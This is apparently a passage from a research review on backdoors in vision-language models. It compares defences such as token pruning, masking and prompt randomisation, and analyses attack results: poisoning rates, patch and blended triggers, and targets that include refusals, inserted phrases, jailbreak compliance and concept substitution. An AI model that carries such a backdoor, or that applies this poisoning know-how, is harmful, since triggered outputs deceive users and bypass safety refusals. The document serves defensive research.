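Publishing the number of pruned tokens for each image would resolve much of this uncertainty. A fair control would then remove the same number at random. An even simpler test would remove only the nine tokens under the patch and keep the other 567, with the removal at the input in one run and after layer 12 in another. If the signal spreads in the early layers, removing the nine tokens at the input should stop the target text, but removing them after layer 12 should not.

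### Triggers without a location

The idea that a trigger's signal stays in its own tokens makes sense for a patch, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a trigger that covers the whole image, because every visual token covers part of it. CleanSight's tests include three whole-image triggers (the blended cartoon, the warped image and the invisible pattern), and *FreqDoor* adds a fourth.

Backdoors with whole-image triggers unsurprisingly survive random token removal, because the 58 remaining tokens all come from patches that the trigger altered. The calculation for the corner patch suggested that more than 40 tokens carry a usable signal, which is easy to believe for the blended cartoon.

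Selective pruning is harder to explain. CleanSight reduced the ASR of the blended cartoon to between 0% and 2.73% on the four datasets, and of the other two whole-image triggers it tested to 0.39% or less. If a random tenth of the tokens is enough to activate the blended backdoor, pruning must leave less usable signal than a random tenth does. It may remove well over 90% of the tokens, or it may leave more tokens but only ones the model hardly uses.

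Zhang and colleagues found that the blended trigger needed a slightly lower threshold than the others before the target text disappeared completely. They suggest that its attention is spread over more tokens. This result fits both explanations and shows that the size of the pruned set matters. A fixed threshold can't remove the same proportion of the signal from a local trigger as from one that covers the whole image.

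These triggers also weaken the idea that particular tokens draw attention away from the others. The target text still appears when random removal deletes most of the regions that attract the most attention. The model may use these regions most when they are available but still be able to use others.

Jiang and colleagues tested only local triggers, so it isn't clear whether zeroing tokens at the input would also stop a whole-image trigger without ruining the caption. If the trigger is a pattern present in every patch, removing it may require zeroing so many tokens that the model can no longer describe the scene.

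### Masking tokens in a diffusion language model

Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, removed tokens in LLaDA-V, a VLM that starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Each blank is represented by a special mask vector, which can also replace a visual token. This is a milder intervention than zeroing the token because the model has seen the mask vector in training, although only in text.

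Wan and colleagues fine-tuned only the adaptor of LLaDA-V, with a 20-by-20-pixel black patch as the trigger. One backdoor produced a refusal, another put a fixed string in front of the answer, and a third made the model describe a dog as a boat.

They chose the tokens to mask without using attention. For each visual token $i$, they estimated how much the first predictions for the answer would change if the mask vector replaced it:

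$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^{\top} J_i^{\top} F J_i\, \Delta e_i$$

$\Delta e_i$ is the difference between the token's vector and the mask vector. $J_i$ describes how the logits of the answer respond to a small change in the token, and $F$ converts a change in the logits into a change in the predicted probabilities. A high score means that the token has a strong influence on what the model is about to write. (The formula is an approximation for small changes, and replacing a whole vector may not be a small change.)

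The ASR fell sharply for all three backdoors as Wan and colleagues masked more of the highest-scoring tokens. With 45% of the tokens masked, the models kept 89% to 91% of their original score on clean questions from MMMU, a test of college-level subjects. When they masked a very high proportion, such as 75%, refusals became slightly more common again. They attribute this to the loss of visual information, since a model given too little of a picture may refuse to answer even without a trigger. The same effect could confuse the results of any removal experiment in which the target text is a refusal.

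The experiment selects visual tokens by their effect on the answer, so it supports the idea that they are on the causal path. It does not show whether that effect depends on unusually high attention, because an influential token could have a high attention weight, distinctive content or both.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the backdoor depends on a small set of influential tokens, but their results leave unclear where the trigger's signal is located. They masked tokens before the language model ran, so any signal in the remaining tokens must have come through the encoder, and it was mostly too weak to produce the target text. That agrees with the PurMM results. But for their full defence they masked 30% of the tokens in LLaDA-V and 50% in LaViDa, another diffusion model, far more than a small patch covers. They may have masked extra tokens to be safe, or their scores may not have ranked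 the trigger's tokens first. Some of the signal may also have been outside the patch's tokens. The paper doesn't report how often the highest-scoring tokens coincide with the patch.

The full defence also retrains the model on the answers it gives with tokens masked, so its final results are only indirect evidence about masking. When Wan and colleagues masked random tokens instead of selected ones, the retrained model still had an ASR of at least 88%. The answers produced under random masking must have contained the target text often enough to preserve the backdoor. With a blended trigger and selective masking, retraining reduced the ASR from 93% to 0.5%. Masking presumably removed the target text from most of the training answers, even though the trigger covered the whole image. However, retraining could have removed what was left.

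## Whether the trigger makes the model ignore the question

Changing the question asked about a triggered image shows whether the model still uses the user's text. Zhang and colleagues argue in the CleanSight paper that the trigger takes attention away from the prompt. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues make a stronger claim about behaviour. They report that when random words replace the question, the answer to a triggered image barely changes and the model stays just as confident. Their defence, Trap on Text (2026), uses this insensitivity to detect triggered images.

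### Replacing the question with random words

Rong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5 with LoRA modules on two sets of questions about pictures, ScienceQA and IconQA. In 10% of the training examples, the image contained a trigger and the answer was a refusal such as "I can't answer this question." The trigger was either a patch or a change to the whole image.

They first measured how much of the answer token's attention went to the image in each layer $l$:

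$$A^{(l)}_{\text{img}} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{img}} \alpha^{(l)}_{\text{answer},t}}{\sum_{t \in \text{img}} \alpha^{(l)}_{\text{answer},t} + \sum_{t \in \text{text}} \alpha^{(l)}_{\text{answer},t}}$$

In LLaVA with the patch trigger, this share was higher on triggered images than on clean ones. Rong and colleagues infer that the model has learned a shortcut from the image to the reply, so that for a triggered image $v'$ and any two questions $q$ and $q'$,

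$$f(v', q) \approx f(v', q')$$

Normalisation alone can increase the image's share, so a larger share doesn't establish that the trigger makes the model ignore the question. The share may also depend on what the model is writing, since it needs the text of the options to choose the right one in a science question but not to produce a memorised refusal.

The defence tests the claim on the output instead. It replaces every token of the prompt with a random one from the vocabulary and runs the model again, which gives a second reply $\tilde{a}$ to compare with the first reply $a$. One test looks for phrases of at least $L$ tokens that occur in both:

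$$\text{Overlap}(a, \tilde{a}) = \{\, s \subset a \cap \tilde{a} : |s| \ge L \,\}$$

A single shared phrase is enough to make the image suspicious. The other test uses the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model strongly favours one word:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_i p_t^{(i)} \log p_t^{(i)}, \qquad \text{CDG} = \big|H(a) - H(\tilde{a})\big|$$

Here $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability of word $i$ at step $t$, $H(a)$ is the average entropy over the reply, and CDG is the confidence drift gap. Random words should make a model less certain about a clean image, so a small gap counts as a sign of a backdoor.

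The table shows the ASR before and after the defence removes the images it flags.

| Model and data set | Patch, before | Patch, after | Whole-image trigger, before | Whole-image trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 98.66% | 0.00% | 99.70% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5, IconQA | 91.19% | 0.00% | 99.77% | 0.00% |
| InternVL2.5, ScienceQA | 98.90% | 0.12% | 99.55% | 0.00% |
| InternVL2.5, IconQA | 94.49% | 0.30% | 100.00% | 0.00% |

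Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.01 percentage points. Rong and colleagues also trained LLaVA to choose at random among differently worded refusals, which should make shared phrases rarer. The defence still reduced the attack success rate from 97.67% to 3.78% for the patch and from 99.31% to 4.54% for the whole-image trigger.

This works very well as a detector on the backdoors tested, all of which were trained to refuse every question.

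### Other explanations for a stable reply

The phrase test detects fixed text in the output, whether or not the rest of the reply depends on the question. Suppose a backdoored model answers the question normally and then adds "Bad model with backdoor injection." If random words replaced the question, the answer would change but the added sentence would stay. The test would flag the image because the two replies share that sentence.

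Stable confidence has a similar explanation. Once a model has written "I can't answer", the remaining words are nearly certain because the sentence appeared many times in training. Suppose the refusal is eight tokens long, and random words raise the entropy of the first token by 1 without affecting the others. The average entropy then rises by only 0.125. In a one-token answer to a clean image, the same increase would raise the average by 1. A small gap could therefore hide considerable uncertainty about whether the model will refuse.

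A further problem is that the target text is a refusal, which is also a sensible response to random words. The phrase test would give the same results if the fine-tuned model refused every meaningless prompt, whatever the image. For a clean image, the model would give a normal answer and then a refusal, which would share no phrase. For a triggered image, both replies would be refusals.

One of Rong and colleagues' results counts against this explanation. A memorised refusal should have low entropy, but the average entropy on clean images rose as they randomised 10%, 50% and then 100% of the prompt. They publish no matching curve for triggered images. A more direct check would be to count how often the model refuses a nonsense prompt about a clean image. Asking a different sensible question about the same image would avoid the problem.

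### The reply that training rewards

Insertion backdoors show that a trigger doesn't have to stop a model from using the question. With the target text removed from its answers, a model backdoored with TrojVLM answered questions about triggered images roughly as accurately as questions about clean ones, which it couldn't have done if it had ignored the questions.

Phantasia is a less straightforward counterexample. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, trained models to answer a hidden question of the attacker's choice whenever the image contains faint noise. If $x'$ is the triggered copy of image $x$, $q$ the user's question and $q_t$ the hidden one, the aim is

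$$f(x', q) = f(x, q_t)$$

In the question-answering experiments, the hidden question was which colours were most prominent in the image. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, BLIP (a predecessor of BLIP-2) gave a reply that counted as an answer to the hidden question for 73.07% of triggered images, compared with 68.50% for BLIP-2 and 43.12% for LLaVA. On clean images, the rates were between 1.3% and 3.5%.

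The reply to a triggered image therefore varies with the scene. When Tran and Nguyen blended triggered images with other photographs, Phantasia's replies changed to suit the blended picture, while an older attack with a fixed target kept producing similar output. Phantasia's attention maps also looked ordinary. For example, attention fell on the waves as the model wrote "waves". But those maps cover only the picture, so they don't show how much attention the question received. Training also rewarded the model for matching the attention of a second model that had been asked the hidden question.

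Phantasia is evidence that a trigger need not lead to a fixed reply, but not that the model takes the question into account. If the attack works as intended, the user's question makes no difference to the reply. Tran and Nguyen tested two defences, which alter the image or filter the output but leave the question unchanged. Trap on Text replaces the prompt with random words, and it might well detect Phantasia because the same picture should still get a similar reply.

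These differences are what we'd expect if the model simply learned the replies it was trained to give. For triggered examples, fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,q}\big[\log p\big(y(x,q) \mid x', q\big)\big]$$

where $y(x,q)$ is the reply the attacker wants. If $y$ is the same for every question, the model with the lowest loss is one whose reply doesn't vary with the question. If $y$ contains the correct answer, a model that ignores the question will have a higher loss.

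*BackdoorVLM* adds three kinds of target to the refusals and appended phrases. A jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Concept substitution makes it call a car a banana. Perceptual hijack makes it respond as if the picture were the Mona Lisa. To produce the training replies for this last target, *BackdoorVLM* gave LLaVA the painting with the original question and instructed it to point out any mismatch between the two, then either answer with reference to the painting or describe it.

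| Target | Reply wanted for a triggered image | Depends on the actual picture? | Depends on the user's question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A fixed sentence | No | No |
| Insertion | The normal answer plus fixed text | Yes | Yes |
| Concept substitution | The normal answer, with "banana" for "car" | Yes | Yes |
| Perceptual hijack | A reply about the Mona Lisa | No | Partly |
| Phantasia | The answer to a hidden question | Yes | No |

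A jailbreak also depends on the user's text, because the reply must comply with the specific request. In one published example of concept substitution, the user asks what has stopped at the intersection, and the model replies that a banana has stopped at a traffic light. The model evidently processed the question and changed one noun in the answer.

The insensitivity that Rong and colleagues found therefore probably results from the target they chose. The network might produce the fixed reply without ever processing the question properly, or it might work out a normal answer and then override it. The logit-lens curves in the CleanSight paper weakly support the second possibility, since the correct answer still led in the middle layers on triggered images.

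### When a word and a picture compete

Making the prompt part of the trigger also tests whether a backdoored model still reads the prompt. *BackdoorVLM* compares text triggers, image triggers and combinations of both. The next table gives the ASR for LLaVA-1.5 as percentages. About 1% of the training examples were poisoned in every row except the last, where about 5% were.

| Trigger | Refusal | Added phrase | Jailbreak | Car called banana | Mona Lisa |
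|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 98.4 |
| Noise patch in the image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| Cartoon blended into the image | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 93.8 |
| Word and noise patch together | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 77.5 | 98.7 |
| Noise patch, 5% poisoned | 99.0 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 71.7 | 65.4 |

The 32.3% for jailbreaks doesn't show that the trigger works, because that model complied with 26.1% of the harmful requests even without the patch.

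Text triggers needed very few poisoned examples, and the patch needed more. The blended cartoon worked at 1% poisoning in LLaVA but much less well in Qwen2.5-VL, where its attack success rate was 64.3% for refusals and 29.9% for the added phrase. With 5% poisoning, the same patch in LLaVA could produce a fixed refusal, a phrase at the end of an answer, or compliance with a particular request, each at least 98% of the time. Evidently, a model can learn targets that depend on the prompt even when the trigger is visual.

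The word accounted for nearly all of the combined trigger's apparent success in the table. In the benchmark's separate tests of each half, the word alone made LLaVA refuse 100% of the time, and the patch alone never did. The text overwhelmed the image, which is almost the reverse of what Rong and colleagues describe.

The two findings are compatible because the models were trained on different cues. Rong and colleagues studied models that had only a visual cue to learn from. In the combined case, the word and the patch always appeared together during training, so either was enough to predict the target, and the model learned the easier one. After that, the training loss does little to make the model learn the other. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct next token, the loss pushes that token's logit up in proportion to $1-p$. Once the word alone has raised $p$ to 0.99, the push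 is about a hundredth of what it was when $p$ was near zero.

The benchmark's longer training runs support this explanation. With 1% poisoning, when the patch was the only trigger used in training, its ASR rose quickly over the first few epochs (passes through the training data). When training paired the patch with the word, the ASR for the patch alone stayed near zero through all five epochs. The model could learn the patch, but didn't when the word was available as an easier cue.

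To make both cues necessary, *BackdoorVLM* adds training examples that contain only one cue and pairs them with ordinary replies. The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for refusals before and after this change. The VL-Trojan attack optimises its patch and a short string of characters instead of using random noise and a fixed word.

| Model and combined trigger | Single-cue examples in training? | Text cue only | Image cue only | Both cues |
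|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, word and noise patch | No | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, word and noise patch | Yes | 79.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VL-Trojan | No | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VL-Trojan | Yes | 9.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, word and noise patch | No | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, word and noise patch | Yes | 9.8% | 0.0% | 93.6% |

LLaVA with the plain patch still relied mostly on the word, but the other two models learned to need both cues. With VL-Trojan's patch in the image, adding the string to the prompt raised the refusal rate from 0% to 98.8%. The prompt can therefore still determine how a model responds to a triggered image.

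Spotting a string is much easier than understanding a question, though. A better test of understanding would be how well these models answered when only the image cue was present, but the benchmark doesn't report that.

Rong and colleagues also tested a combined trigger, with "banana" appended to the prompt, and those results are harder to explain. Without the defence, the ASR was only 32.02% for the patch and 21.76% for the whole-image trigger. Trap on Text reduced these to 4.46% and 0.69%, so it caught about 86% and 97% of the successful attacks. But Trap on Text replaces the whole prompt with random tokens, which also removes "banana". If the backdoor needed that word, the second reply should have been normal and shared no phrase with the first. Perhaps the image trigger alone was enough in those cases, or the model refused because the prompt was nonsense. Testing the image trigger without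 the word would help distinguish these explanations, but they don't report that test.

### A test with two targets

A fair test would train two backdoored models from the same base model, using the same trigger, pictures and questions, and change only the target. One model would learn to replace every answer with a fixed sentence, and the other would learn to add that sentence to its normal answer. Researchers would then make the same measurements on both. If the trigger itself blocks the question, the second model's answers to triggered images should also depend less on the question. If the training target causes the insensitivity, the normal part of those answers should change with the question as much as it does for clean images.

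No published study appears to have made this comparison in full. *BackdoorVLM* trained refusal and insertion backdoors with the same triggers and models, but it scored the quality of captions and answers only on clean inputs. For triggered inputs, it reports only the ASR. For insertion, it checked only whether the output ended with the target phrase, so the answer before that phrase could have been wrong. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) built a similar collection of 36 backdoors, combining six attacks, three models and both kinds of target, to test a method for repairing backdoored models.

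Wei and colleagues also measured something inside the network that could help. For each layer, they calculated how sharply each token's vector changes direction before the next layer, then added up the changes separately for the visual and text tokens. With $\mathcal{A}$ as one of these two groups and $\mathcal{S}$ as both together, the contribution of a group is

$$C^{(l)}_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \Big(1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l+1)}\big)\Big)$$

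where $H_t^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $t$ in layer $l$. For an image trigger in LLaVA-1.5, a backdoored model and a clean one differed mainly in the visual tokens of the deeper layers, and the contribution of the text stayed close to zero. This might suggest that the model processes the question normally, but the formula divides by the total number of tokens. With 576 visual tokens and 40 text tokens, an increase of 0.05 at every text position would add only 0.003 to the total, while the same increase at every visual position would add 0.047. Averaging within each group, as the team's repair method does, would be more informative here.

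The question can't affect the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with either kind of backdoor. If one model uses the question and the other doesn't, the difference must therefore arise at the text positions, either in the question or after it.

For the output, a measure from Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cues*, would be more suitable than looking for shared phrases. It compares the model's next-token probabilities for the full input, $p_t^{\text{full}}$, with those for the image alone, $p_t^{\text{img}}$, and the text alone, $p_t^{\text{txt}}$:

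$$g_t = \text{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{full}}, p_t^{\text{img}}\big) - \text{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{full}}, p_t^{\text{txt}}\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a triggered image makes the question irrelevant, removing the text should change the probabilities little and removing the image should change them a lot, so $g_t$ should be clearly negative. Huang and colleagues found that this gap separated poisoned examples from clean ones for image, text and combined triggers.

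They followed the gap $g_t$ over the first five tokens of the reply, which suits a refusal, but an insertion backdoor may write a whole sentence of normal answer before the target text begins. Researchers would have to follow $g_t$ to the end of the reply for the test with two targets. If the training target explains the insensitivity, the gap in the insertion model should look normal while the model answers the question and turn sharply negative only when the target text begins.
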